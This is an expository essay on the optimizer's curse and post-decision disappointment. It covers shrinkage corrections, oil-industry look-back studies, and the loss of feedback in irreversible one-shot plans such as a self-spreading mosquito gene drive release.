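# Irreversible one-shot plans and the loss of post-audit feedback

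## Why the chosen plan tends to fall short of its forecast

Companies and governments approve large projects based on forecasts of their costs and revenues. Once a project has run for a while, its owner can do a post-audit, which compares the results with the forecast used to approve it (oil firms call this a look-back). A firm that has made two hundred similar investments and audited them all can see how far it overestimates on average and correct the next forecast before committing to the project.

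Some plans give no such chance. Suppose a health ministry has to approve or reject a proposal to release an engineered mosquito strain, which will spread on its own through the wild population and could end malaria in the region. The proposal comes from a planner, a system that generates candidate plans, scores each one and proposes the one with the best score. The planner might be an AI system or a team of analysts with an optimisation program. Either way, it scores plans using a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action, so it can compare a million release schemes without releasing any mosquitoes. The forecast for the winning scheme is excellent. But the release is a one-shot plan, meaning that its decisive outcome becomes visible only after commitment, when nobody can undo it or use the lesson on a second attempt.

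The planner picked the highest-scoring plan out of many. That gives the official reason to expect less than the forecast, even if the world model isn't biased toward optimism and nobody has tampered with the numbers.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They use "true value" to mean the expected value an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power, so a plan with a high true value can still turn out badly through bad luck. Each option i has a true value m_i and an estimated value V_i. An estimate is unbiased if its errors above and below m_i would cancel out over many repetitions of the analysis. Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value.

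Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a very short proof that unbiased estimates still lead to disappointment on average. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then:

V_c − m_c ≥ V_c − m_b ≥ V_b − m_b

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. Which option is b depends only on the true values, so the error in its estimate, V_b − m_b, averages zero. The disappointment on the left-hand side must therefore average zero or more. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) proves that this average is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option. The argument does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

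The size of the effect does depend on such things. Smith and Winkler take three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance one. The highest of the three estimates falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times the winner looks better than it is, and over all cases the expected disappointment is 0.85, or 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. With more options the figure grows:

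| Options compared | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The rows up to ten candidates are from Smith and Winkler. The last two rows use the same calculation, the mean of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Going from a hundred candidates to a million less than doubles the figure, but nearly five standard deviations is still a lot to subtract from a forecast.

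Others had noticed the effect before it had this name. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers, argued in 1971 that a company bidding for oil leases tends to win the tracts it has overvalued, even if its estimates are right on average. Economists have often disputed whether real bidders make this mistake, according to the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, and Porter and his co-authors concluded that bidders for federal offshore leases between 1954 and 1970 were aware of the effect. Brown wrote in 1974 about the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects, and Harrison and March described the general case in 1984 and called it postdecision surprise.

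### How far the figures carry over to a real planner

Equal true values are the worst case, because then even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. If the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the analyst picks the truly best one 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21. The 2006 paper gave these disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does as the options move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

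The shortfall also tends to be smaller when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler's example is a set of strategies for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. Suppose two options have equal true value, and each is equally likely to look too good or too bad by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good, and the analyst will choose that one. If the errors always go together, the chance is 50% and the chosen estimate is right on average. The mosquito schemes might all depend on one assumed rate of mating between released and wild insects. If that rate is wrong, every scheme's forecast is wrong in much the same way, and choosing among them adds little to the error but doesn't remove any of it. Such errors may average out over the years for a firm with many unrelated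 projects, but a ministry with one release has no other projects to offset them.

A wide search combines the two conditions. Many of a planner's million candidates are small variations on one another, with nearly the same true value and error, so they are probably equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws.

The table can also understate the disappointment, because it assumes that very large errors are as rare as they are in a normal distribution. This assumption hardly matters for the best of three options but matters a great deal for the best of a million, since the winner then comes from the extreme tail. If the errors follow a double-exponential (Laplace) distribution, which has fatter tails, with the same variance, the expected disappointment with a million equal options is about 9.7 standard deviations instead of 4.86. A reviewer will rarely know the shape of the tail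 that far out.

The assumption that the estimates are unbiased also looks generous for a planner. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied a situation very close to the planner's, in which researchers fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use a model to estimate how much better the policy is. In a sample of 55 such papers from the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated the policy with the same kind of model that had produced it, and 35 of those 53 used the exact same model.

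Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, which is within the 22–75% range from published studies of refugee matching.

They also show that high accuracy on held-out data, good calibration, and using separate data to choose and to evaluate a plan do not protect against this problem. A model can be accurate on the cases it has seen and wrong about the unusual combinations that an optimiser searches for. The experiment shows that a planner's own forecast can report a large gain where there is none, and that the usual checks of model quality would not reveal the error. It doesn't prove that the published gains are false. One of the refugee-matching teams has since started to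 measure its gains without relying on a model, and Bastani and colleagues call the early results promising.

### Correcting the forecast

None of this makes the top-scoring plan a bad choice. The problem is the value attached to it, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. The ministry's decision depends mostly on that value, because the alternatives are to leave the mosquitoes alone or continue with bed nets, whose effects it knows fairly well.

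Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the forecast, the reviewer writes down what plans of this sort are usually worth: a normal distribution with mean M (the prior mean) and variance S (the prior variance). The reference class is the set of past cases that the reviewer treats as comparable for this purpose. The forecast V equals the true value m plus a normal error with mean zero and variance E. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of m once V is known is proportional to the prior density times the density of the error, and so to

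exp[ −(m − M)²/2S − (V − m)²/2E ].

This is again a normal curve in m, so its mean sits at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (m − M)/S = (V − m)/E, and solving for m gives

corrected value = a × V + (1 − a) × M, where a = S/(S + E).

This correction, called shrinkage, moves an estimate toward the average of comparable cases, and moves noisier estimates further. If the forecasts are perfect, E is zero, a is one, and the forecast is unchanged. If they are mostly noise, a is close to zero and the corrected value is close to the prior mean.

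The correction removes the expected disappointment because, given everything the reviewer has seen, each option's true value equals, on average, its corrected value. This holds for every option and every set of forecasts, so it also holds for whichever option ranks highest.

When all the candidates have the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage doesn't change their order. When they differ, the order can change completely. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with ten options whose true values vary a lot (standard deviation 4) and whose estimates have small random errors (standard deviation 1), and ten more whose true values vary little (1) and whose estimates are very noisy (10). An option from the noisy group is much more likely to have the highest estimate. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 15 in the noisy group, where a is 1/101, shrinks to about 0.15, while an unbiased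 estimate of 5 in the accurate group, where a is 16/17, shrinks only to 4.7. A planner that compares a well-understood scheme with an exotic one on raw scores will therefore tend to recommend the exotic one.

The formula is easy to apply once M, S and E are known. Suppose that a planner compares 100 schemes, and that their forecasts average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. If they are independent and normal, the best of them should come out near 20. The spread of the forecasts gives the reviewer the sum of S and E, which is 16, but it does not show how the 16 divides between real differences and noise:

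- If S is 12 and E is 4, the corrected value of the top scheme is 17.5.
- If S is 4 and E is 12, it is 12.5.
- If the schemes are all equally good and the differences are pure noise, it is 10.

The planner's output looks the same in all three cases, but if bed nets are worth 15, the ministry should go ahead in the first case and refuse in the other two. This assumes that the average forecast, 10, is right. If the world model overestimates the value of every scheme by some fixed amount, the reviewer has to estimate that amount too, as a fourth number, and subtract it first. Budget reviewers call this subtraction a haircut.

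Analysts usually estimate the prior and the error variance from past outcomes. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö assume that the analyst has estimated both distributions from past decisions, and Gelman recommends hierarchical models, which estimate the prior from many related cases together. Ben-Haim notes that the Bayesian solution removes the curse, but asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The oil company with two hundred wells can reasonably estimate them from its own record, but this is much harder for the ministry. The ministry can write down a prior, and the proof works with any prior it chooses. But the proof guarantees that the ministry will not be disappointed on average only if its prior and its error variance are right, and without outcomes there is little evidence of whether they are.

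### Optimism, overstatement and selection

Forecasts can also be too high for reasons unrelated to choosing the best of many options. Forecasters tend to sincerely expect things to go better than they do, which is called optimism bias. People who gain from a plan's approval may also deliberately overstate its value, as when a promoter understates a project's cost to get it funded. Either can inflate the forecast of a plan that had no competitors, whereas the optimizer's curse requires a choice between options.

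Thaler (1988) describes an auction experiment in which selection led to losses even though bidders were pessimistic on average. Students in 12 classes bid for jars worth $8 each and also guessed their value. The average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01. This is the winner's curse, which arises in the same way as a chosen plan's shortfall, except that the estimates come from several people and the auction selects the person who most overestimates the prize.

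Researchers who see only the shortfall can easily misidentify its cause. Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found that large infrastructure projects tend to cost more and deliver less than their developers forecast, and they attributed this to intentional misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that selection alone can produce the same pattern even when the forecasts are unbiased. Their argument shows only that selection could explain the pattern, so it doesn't rule out misrepresentation by developers.

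Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of an overrun comes from systematic bias and how much from selection. They studied 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder, and treated each bid as an estimate of what the job would cost the state. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. To separate the two causes, they used the 131 contracts with a single bid, where selection could play no part. They attribute 24% of the overrun to systematic bias and 67% to selection, with 9% unexplained.

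The ranges are wide (0 to 45% for systematic bias, 49 to 82% for selection), but even the low end for selection is above the high end for systematic bias. Both estimates assume that single-bid contracts have the same kind of errors as the others, which is open to doubt because a contractor who knows that nobody else is bidding may well price the job differently. If the estimates are right, fining dishonest forecasters or training optimistic ones would leave most of the overrun in place.

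The estimate was possible only because the state had kept the losing bids. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but an analyst who looked only at the chosen options would have attributed all of it to bias. The ministry would have even less data after the release, with only one forecast and one result. If the result fell short, an optimistic model, a dishonest promoter, an unlucky selection or bad luck could each explain the shortfall.

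## How firms use past results to correct forecasts, and how well it has worked

A firm that repeats the same kind of investment is better placed than the ministry to explain a shortfall, and it can use post-audits in three ways. First, it can measure bias, meaning how far and in which direction results differ from forecasts on average. Second, it can find the causes of errors and fix the faulty part of its forecasting method. Third, it can hold forecasters accountable, which gives them a reason to be careful because they expect their forecasts to be compared with the results.

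Firms need results from many projects to measure forecast bias, but one well-documented failure can be enough to find a cause of error. They can hold forecasters accountable only if those forecasters are still there when the results come in. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, note that on very large projects such as oil fields, forecasters have often moved on before production starts.

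Much of the published evidence comes from the oil industry, although Citron (2020), in *Performance Tracking*, complains that even there such studies are rare.

### The procedure

A complete post-audit has seven steps:

1. Archive the forecast before the decision, with its range and, if possible, the forecasts for the options that lost.
2. Record the outcome on the same measure as the forecast.
3. Divide the outcome by the forecast. A ratio of 0.8 means that the project delivered 20% less than forecast.
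4. Look for the causes of the misses.
5. Fit a correction to the ratios.
6. Test the correction on projects that played no part in fitting it.
7. Apply it to the next forecast, before anyone decides on the project.

The way forecasts are recorded and archived can change how accurate they appear. *Production Forecasting*, by Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, compared forecasts with output for 56 Norwegian offshore oil fields. Only 32 of the fields had usable forecast ranges for the main comparison, and 84% of those produced less than the mean forecast over their first four years. Nesvold and Bratvold later recovered forecasts that the earlier study had discarded because of misprints and errors, and added newer data. Of the 66 fields that then had four years of production, almost 70% fell short, which is noticeably better but still poor. Early official guidelines also didn't specify what probabilities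 the low and high forecasts should represent, so Bratvold and colleagues had to assume 10% and 90%.

The Norwegian projects started production 202 days late on average. Both studies shift the forecast to start in the same year as actual production, so that delays don't count as poor output. This isolates errors about the oil in the ground, but leaves out the company's losses from the delays.

Comparing a field's production with its forecast also becomes less fair as the field ages, because companies abandon disappointing fields and invest more in good ones. After ten years, the average field has produced about as much as forecast, but the forecast assumed none of the extra spending. The ten-year ratio therefore compares the forecast for the approved plan with the results of a more expensive one.

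Finding causes depends more on judgment. In *Exploration look-back analyses*, Norway's oil regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, sorted the dry drilling targets of 2007–16 by the main reason for failure. In the North Sea, the most common reason (46%) was that the source rock was missing or the oil had not migrated to the target. In the Norwegian Sea, it was a failed trap (38%), where the rock had not held the oil in place. A company that applied the North Sea finding to the Norwegian Sea would have worked on the wrong problem. The regulator also warns that a dry target usually has several causes, which can be hard to determine with certainty.

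### A correction for Norwegian oil fields

Nesvold and Bratvold carried out the fitting and testing steps on 71 fields that started production between 1995 and 2020. When a company decides to develop a field, it gives the regulator low, mean and high forecasts of output. Output should have a 10% chance of falling below the low forecast and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one. In their first five years, the fields produced around 20% less than the mean forecast. The ranges between the low and high forecasts were also much too narrow. They should have contained 80% of the outcomes, but contained fewer than 30% after the second year and only about half from the fourth year on.

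For each production year, Nesvold and Bratvold multiply the operator's mean forecast of cumulative output separately by three factors to get corrected low, middle and high forecasts. The middle factor is the average ratio of outcome to forecast, so the corrected middle forecasts are right on average. They choose the low factor so that a tenth of the fields produce less than the corrected low forecast, and the high factor so that a tenth produce more than the corrected high forecast.

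| Production year | Low factor | Mean factor | High factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.68 |

Suppose an operator expects a new field to yield 10 million cubic metres of oil by the end of its fourth year. The corrected forecast is 7.9 million, with a 10% chance of less than 3.1 million and a 10% chance of more than 11.3 million. The range extends further down than up, possibly because pipes, valves and processing equipment limit how much oil a good field can deliver.

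The factors are uncertain. For years 2 to 5, the 90% interval for the mean factor is roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The low and high factors are based on even less data, because a tenth of 66 fields is only six or seven.

In a second version, Nesvold and Bratvold multiplied the operators' low, mean and high forecasts by separate factors. In year 4, the factors left the high forecast almost unchanged and cut the low one to 42% of its original value. This version did no better than the one that used only the mean, so the operators' low and high cases, which should have reflected a wide range of geological possibilities, added little or nothing to the mean.

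They tested the factors with tenfold cross-validation, dividing the fields into ten groups and testing each group with factors fitted on the other nine. On the held-out fields, average output matched the corrected mean forecast, and the corrected ranges contained about the right share of outcomes. But every group mixed old and new fields, so the test can't measure how well a correction lasts. When the factors were fitted only on older fields, the corrected forecasts for newer fields were too optimistic.

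Nesvold and Bratvold also tested a forecast that didn't use the operators' yearly figures. They combined the production curves of 19 abandoned fields, giving the most weight to those closest in size to the new field. They then scaled the result to the total volume the operator expected to recover, so the forecast still relied partly on the operator's judgment. It did almost as well as the corrected forecasts and far better than the operators' own. This suggests that most of the detailed modelling of how a field would produce over time had not improved the forecasts. Nesvold and Bratvold call the finding somewhat dispiriting, given what the industry spends on such models. Equinor, the largest operator in Norwegian waters, paid for the study, though the results don't reflect well on it.

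The shortfall is more serious than it looks because early oil is worth the most. When production is discounted at 8% a year, the median field delivered less than three quarters of its forecast volume over the first four years. Nesvold and Bratvold argue that companies with unbiased forecasts would have chosen different projects, or different designs for the same ones. A forecast range that is too narrow costs money even when a field does better than expected, because the company hasn't paid for the capacity to produce the extra oil.

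A firm can correct a single analyst's forecasts in much the same way. Capen found in the 1970s that people's ranges stayed too narrow even after a warning, so *Measuring and Improving the Reliability of Probabilistic Assessments in Petroleum Engineering* (Alarfaj, 2018) describes how to adjust the numbers after the analyst submits them, rather than asking the analyst for wider ranges.

In the worked example, an analyst is 80% confident that a project is worth between $80 million and $120 million. In the look-back, past results fell below this analyst's low figures 42% of the time instead of the expected 10%, and below the high figures 83% of the time instead of 90%. The firm therefore treats $80 million as the 42nd percentile and $120 million as the 83rd, fits a lognormal curve (a normal curve on a logarithmic scale) through those two points, and uses the curve's 10th and 90th percentiles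 as the corrected range. That range is $55 million to $135 million, and the median drops from about $98 million to about $86 million.

The firm needs to know whether the misses fell above or below the analyst's ranges. If it knew only that 41% of results had landed inside them, it might assume that the misses were evenly split and widen the range in both directions. The same method would then give $60 million to $159 million, which would correct the analyst's overconfidence but not the optimism.

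### How many projects it takes

Results vary so much from project to project that a short record says little about bias. Suppose the ratio of outcome to forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average ratio over n independent projects then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. If a firm finds an average shortfall of 20%, the interval excludes zero only when

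1.96 × 0.5/√n < 0.20,

which means that n must be greater than 24. So the firm needs about 25 projects before it can say with the usual confidence that its forecasts are too high at all.

| Projects audited | 95% interval around a 20% shortfall |
|---|---|
| 5 | −24% to 64% |
| 10 | −11% to 51% |
| 25 | 0.4% to 39.6% |
| 71 | 8% to 32% |
| 200 | 13% to 27% |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for oil fields, since Nesvold and Bratvold's interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, from about 70 fields, implies a similar figure.

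Even 25 projects is an optimistic minimum. With that number, the firm can tell that it has a bias, but not whether to subtract 1% or 39%. The calculation also assumes that the firm observes a shortfall of exactly 20%. If the true shortfall is 20%, a firm with 25 projects will observe a smaller one about half the time, and will then be unable to rule out zero. It needs about 50 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Projects that rely on the same oil price or seismic method share some of their errors, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 independent projects.

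Collecting enough results takes a long time for large investments. A company that approves two fields a year needs more than twelve years to collect 25, and then has to wait for the last ones to produce. By then it may have changed its forecasting method, so the record would cover forecasts made with the old method.

Forecast ranges that are far too narrow can be detected sooner. Alarfaj simulated forecasters with known biases and checked how many past forecasts it would take to detect each bias. About ten were enough to indicate a moderate bias, where the forecaster's range leaves out half of the true distribution. Two or three were enough for an extreme one, where it leaves out nine tenths. Samples this small indicate only the existence and direction of a bias, and don't give a reliable figure for correcting it.

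A firm can build a record faster by pooling the forecasts of all its analysts. But as Alarfaj points out, a pooled record averages reliable analysts with biased ones and can hide the difference between them. Separate records would show who is biased, but each would contain fewer projects, making it hard to hold an individual accountable for errors unless they are very large or very consistent.

### Have oil companies learned?

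The best evidence that firms can use past results to correct their forecasts comes from Bond, Citron and Weaver, in *Recommended practices in exploration assurance*. They describe how Amoco, an American oil company, began comparing the total volume of oil and gas it discovered each year with its forecast for that year's wells. In each of the first three years, Amoco discovered less than the volume that the forecast gave it an 80% chance of exceeding. If the forecasts had been sound and the years independent, the chance of three such years in a row would have been 1 in 125.

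The company then offered its technical staff a reward if the year's result fell between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast. For the next three years, the results stayed within the bounds management had set.

In the seventh year the company found far more than it had forecast. Two of the 48 wells it had drilled accounted for the difference. The review after drilling traced both to the same error in converting seismic travel times into depths. The company corrected the method in all its exploration work, and in the eighth year the results were back within bounds.

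The seventh year shows why finding the causes of errors is worthwhile even when a firm can measure its bias. The error came from two wells, too few for any statistical correction to detect. Lowering the forecast based on the first three years would have increased the seventh year's error, since that forecast was already too low.

Still, this is one company's history, with nothing to compare it to. Bond, Citron and Weaver all work for Rose & Associates, a consultancy that advises oil companies on such reviews, and Citron was on Amoco's review team in the 1990s. The series first appeared in *Fourteen Years of Risk Assessment at Amoco and BP*, by McMaster and Carragher, who worked for BP after it merged with Amoco. They also report that the share of commercially successful wells rose from under 20% to over 60%.

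Better forecasting can't explain all of that improvement. Over the same period, the share of high-risk wells fell from more than 60% to less than 10%, and a company that drills safer prospects will succeed more often even if its forecasts are no more accurate. In addition, the success figures cover BP alone up to 1990 and BP and Amoco together afterward, so the mix of companies changed at about the time the formal reviews began.

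According to McMaster and Carragher, BP's results also improved, although it did not tie pay to the accuracy of its forecasts. It rated risks with a traffic-light system and relied on peer review. So either there are several ways to learn from past results, or something else, such as better seismic images, helped both companies. Amoco's reward also had a weakness, because the easiest way to land in the middle of a forecast range is to widen the range. A run of years within bounds could therefore partly reflect more cautious ranges rather than better estimates.

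Bond and colleagues also cite Chevron and ExxonMobil. Chevron's predictions improved after it introduced a common method for assessing prospects, according to a 1997 paper. One of the paper's authors later said that most of the gain came from combining this method with rigorous independent review. ExxonMobil compared its forecast chances of economic success with the actual success rate for 553 prospects drilled between 1994 and 2015, well above the 50 or so projects in the calculation above. But both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a company whose forecasts turned out embarrassingly wrong has less reason to publish the comparison.

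The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's figures do not have this problem, because every operator has to report to it. They show little learning over a long period. In applications for the eighth to fourteenth licensing rounds, companies overestimated the size of their discoveries by an average factor of 2.2. The regulator suspected that companies might inflate these figures for strategic reasons, so it also looked at estimates they made just before drilling. The factor was 2.5 for wells drilled between 1990 and 1997, and it was still 2.5 for 1998 to 2007, even though most prospects in that period had been covered by three-dimensional seismic surveys.

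For 2007 to 2016 the factors were 1.4 for oil and 2.1 for gas. This might be progress, at least for oil, but the regulator had changed its method and says that the figures are not directly comparable. The new study counts each drilling target separately, whereas the older ones counted wells, and it leaves out discoveries that nobody had forecast. Even on the new count, only 58% of the oil discoveries and 47% of the gas discoveries fell within the forecast range.

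The same companies understated their chance of finding anything and overstated the size of what they would find. A manager who responded to the regulator's figures by lowering every number in a proposal would have corrected the volumes but made the probabilities less accurate.

Production forecasts followed a similar pattern. Bratvold and colleagues plotted the shortfalls by the year the company approved each field and drew a smoothed curve through them. The curve starts at a 51% shortfall in 1996, improves steadily until output slightly exceeds the forecast in 2008, then worsens to a 51% shortfall again in 2017. Over the same two decades, the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%.

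The end of the curve probably makes recent forecasts look worse than they were. For fields approved in 2015, 2016 and 2017, Bratvold and colleagues had only three, two and one years of production, and the first calendar year can be misleading. If a forecast assumes a January start and the field opens in November, first-year production will fall far short of the forecast whatever the reservoir is like. Nesvold and Bratvold leave out the first year for this reason and compare every field after four calendar years. They still find that the forecasts got worse over the three decades. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the forecasts have not improved, but it is less certain how bad the latest ones are.

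Bratvold and colleagues suspect that some of the overestimation is deliberate. Shortfalls tended to be larger when oil prices were low, and they suggest that companies then need a higher production forecast to get a project approved. The statistical link is weak. The oil price explains only 5% of the variation in the smoothed shortfall curve in the same year. With a three-year lag it explains 57%, but smoothing makes neighbouring years look alike, and anyone who tries several lags will tend to find one that fits.

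Selection could produce the same pattern even if the forecasts were unbiased. When prices are low, only the fields with the highest forecasts are profitable enough to approve, and these forecasts are the most likely to contain a large positive error. Bratvold and colleagues also reject bad luck as an explanation because random errors should average close to zero, but the optimizer's curse means this would be true only across all the fields companies considered, not across the ones they chose. Companies still should have corrected their forecasts, because a 20% shortfall is just as useful for adjusting the next forecast whether optimism or selection caused it.

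One reason the companies didn't adjust is that the results often don't reach the people who make the forecasts. Citron describes a 2015 survey in which 37 of 48 teams that review exploration proposals inside oil companies said they regularly looked back at wells after drilling. About half of the 37 reported the collected results to management each year, and only 40% shared them with the exploration staff, who make the estimates. Bratvold and colleagues complain that the industry developed elaborate forecasting systems without a comparable effort to check how they performed. Their main advice is to track how forecasts compare with results.

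Weather forecasters, by contrast, check their forecasts against results. A seven-day forecast is reportedly now as accurate as a five-day forecast was 22 years earlier. Weather forecasters get a new result every day, while an oil company may wait years for one. But the Norwegian operators had decades of results, and the correction that removes most of the bias requires little more than multiplication.

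Repetition lets firms correct their forecasts but doesn't guarantee that they will. In JPT's *Optimism Trap*, an article on a 2025 industry conference, a Petrobras geologist was still warning that discoveries can turn out 10 to 100 times smaller than forecast.

### Capital budgeting in other industries

Outside oil, some of the evidence comes from asking managers about their own firms' forecasts. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, reports Pruitt and Gitman's survey of finance officers at Fortune 500 companies. Of those who replied, 80% thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Among these, 37% thought the overstatement was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience. Because these are opinions and not ratios of outcome to forecast, a reviewer can't use them to work out how much to subtract.

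Many firms correct forecasts without a formal post-audit. In the same survey, 59% agreed that decision-makers generally see forecasts as optimistic and adjust them, while 20% disagreed. But if the people who write proposals expect a reviewer to cut their forecasts by 20%, they can inflate them by 25% beforehand, so the informal adjustment puts those who don't inflate theirs at a disadvantage.

Some firms seem to make the adjustment through the hurdle rate, the minimum return that a project must promise. Rasmusen quotes a complaint from the *Harvard Business Review* about companies that demanded pretax returns of 30% or more while earning less than 20%. He argues that this can be rational. Suppose a firm's current method is worth 100, new methods are worth 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the firm's estimates have random errors with the same standard deviation. The firm should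 then adopt a new method only if it estimates the method's value to be at least 110. A manager could find this threshold by trial and error, raising it until the adopted methods beat the old ones, without understanding why it works.

A high hurdle rate is a crude way to correct forecasts. It penalises distant returns much more than early ones, whether or not the forecasts of distant returns are worse. The Norwegian fields needed a larger correction in the early years, when their cumulative output was furthest below forecast.

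Informal adjustments also make post-audits harder to interpret. If a board mentally takes 20% off every proposal, the archived forecast is not the number the board used to decide. In Rasmusen's model, most adopted projects fall short of their original estimates even when the manager discounts those estimates correctly. An auditor who compared results with the original estimates would find a shortfall every year and might conclude that the firm never learns, even though its decisions were sound.

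This could also excuse the Norwegian operators. Their official forecasts stayed too high, but their boards might have known that and allowed for it. There is some evidence against this for Equinor. Bratvold and colleagues quote a 2012 paper in which staff of the company, then called Statoil, reported that it approved projects and chose between designs using the mean values. If so, the uncorrected forecasts affected what the company built. An auditor would need both the original forecast and the reviewer's adjusted one to settle the question for any firm, so it is worth archiving them together.

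Accounting researchers have also studied whether companies that use post-audits perform better. Myers, Gordon and Hamer examined this in 1991, and Gordon and Smith (1992), in *Postauditing capital expenditures and firm performance*, considered the role of asymmetric information, where the managers who propose a project know more about it than the executives who approve it. Post-audits should matter more when this gap is wide, because executives then have few other ways to check what they were told. But a correlation between audits and performance is weak evidence that audits help, because well-run firms may be more likely both to audit their projects and to make money for other reasons.

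### Rejected projects leave no results

Even a perfect post-audit covers only the projects that the firm approved. If the firm corrects its forecasts too weakly, it will approve bad projects and see them fall short. It tends to miss corrections that are too harsh, because it never learns how the good projects it rejected would have performed.

It also affects the correction, because the average shortfall among approved projects is not the right correction for each of them. Suppose that similar projects are worth 10 on average and that half of the variance in their forecasts is noise. By the shrinkage formula, a project with a forecast of 12 is worth about 11, and one with a forecast of 20 about 15. If the firm approves both, it will see ratios of actual to forecast value of 0.92 and 0.75, and may settle on an average factor of 0.83. If it then applies that factor to another pair of projects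 with the same forecasts, it will correct the 12 to 10 and the 20 to 16.7, instead of to 11 and 15.

The factor is right on average, but it reduces the modest project's forecast too much and the impressive one's too little. If the firm requires a value of at least 10.5, it will now reject a project worth 11, and no later audit will reveal the mistake. With enough projects, the firm could avoid this by varying the correction with the size of the forecast, but it would then have to estimate more numbers from the same results.

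Keeping the forecasts of rejected options helps with part of the problem, as it did with California's highway contracts. But if nobody built the project, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. A firm that makes many small investments can get some of these outcomes by approving a few projects just below its threshold and tracking their results. This is much less practical for an oil company, since nearly all the Norwegian fields cost around a billion dollars or more.

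## Deciding whether a plan is one-shot and what feedback is lost

An oil company that overestimates one field can use the result when it appraises the next. The health ministry may get no such use out of its mosquito release. But calling the release "irreversible" or "unprecedented" doesn't settle how much feedback the ministry would lose, because a plan can lose one kind of feedback and keep the others. Four questions help an approver tell the losses apart:

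1. Can the outcome be undone? If not, the approver loses the chance to repair the damage.
2. Will anyone be in a position to decide again? If not, nobody can use the lesson.
3. Will the outcome be visible before the point of commitment? If not, the approver loses the chance to stop.
4. Are there comparable past cases? If not, the approver has no measured correction to apply to the forecast.

A plan is one-shot if the answers to the first three questions are all no. Past cases don't change that, but they make the forecast much easier to correct. Donating a kidney is a one-shot decision, but a donor can rely on the records of many thousands of earlier donors.

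Commitment can also come earlier than it seems. If a field trial of a self-spreading mosquito releases enough fertile insects for the strain to establish itself, it amounts to a full release, even if the ministry approved only a trial.

### Four plans compared

| Plan | Can anyone undo it? | Can anyone decide again? | Is the outcome visible before commitment? | Are there comparable cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
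| Exploration well | No, but the loss is usually just the cost of the well | Yes, often within months | No | Hundreds |
| Planetary landing | No | Yes, with another craft, years later | No | A few, with varied designs |
| Self-spreading gene drive | Probably not | Only for other places or species | Partly, from cages and models | Only loose ones, such as species introduced to control pests |
| Plan whose failure ends the decision-maker | No | Not by the decision-maker | No | None that failed, in its own record |

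An exploration well is irreversible because a company can't recover the money spent on a dry hole, yet it is the standard case for a post-audit. The answers in the table describe an ordinary dry well, but the 2010 blowout at the Macondo exploration well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. An approver should therefore ask the questions about the worst plausible outcome as well as the usual one.

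A planetary lander gets one attempt, but the agency that built it can learn from a crash. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Its reviewers concluded that the engines had most likely shut down too early because the software mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for touchdown. They couldn't confirm this because the craft sent no data during its descent. NASA had later landers transmit during descent. In 2008 it landed Phoenix, which reused a lander of similar design from a cancelled mission. How much an agency can learn from a failure depends partly on what the craft records, so an approver can make such recording a condition of approval.

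A gene drive is a genetic element that nearly all offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread even if it harms the insects that carry it. If a ministry released one into a mosquito population and the release went badly, the ministry would survive and might learn a lot. But it couldn't use the lesson on the same population, and a neighbouring country could use it only if the drive had not already crossed the border.

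If a plan fails and ends the decision-maker, others may still be able to learn from the failure. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). If a company stakes all its capital on one project and goes bankrupt, the loss is terminal for the company, but its competitors can learn from it. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so nobody would be left to learn from it.

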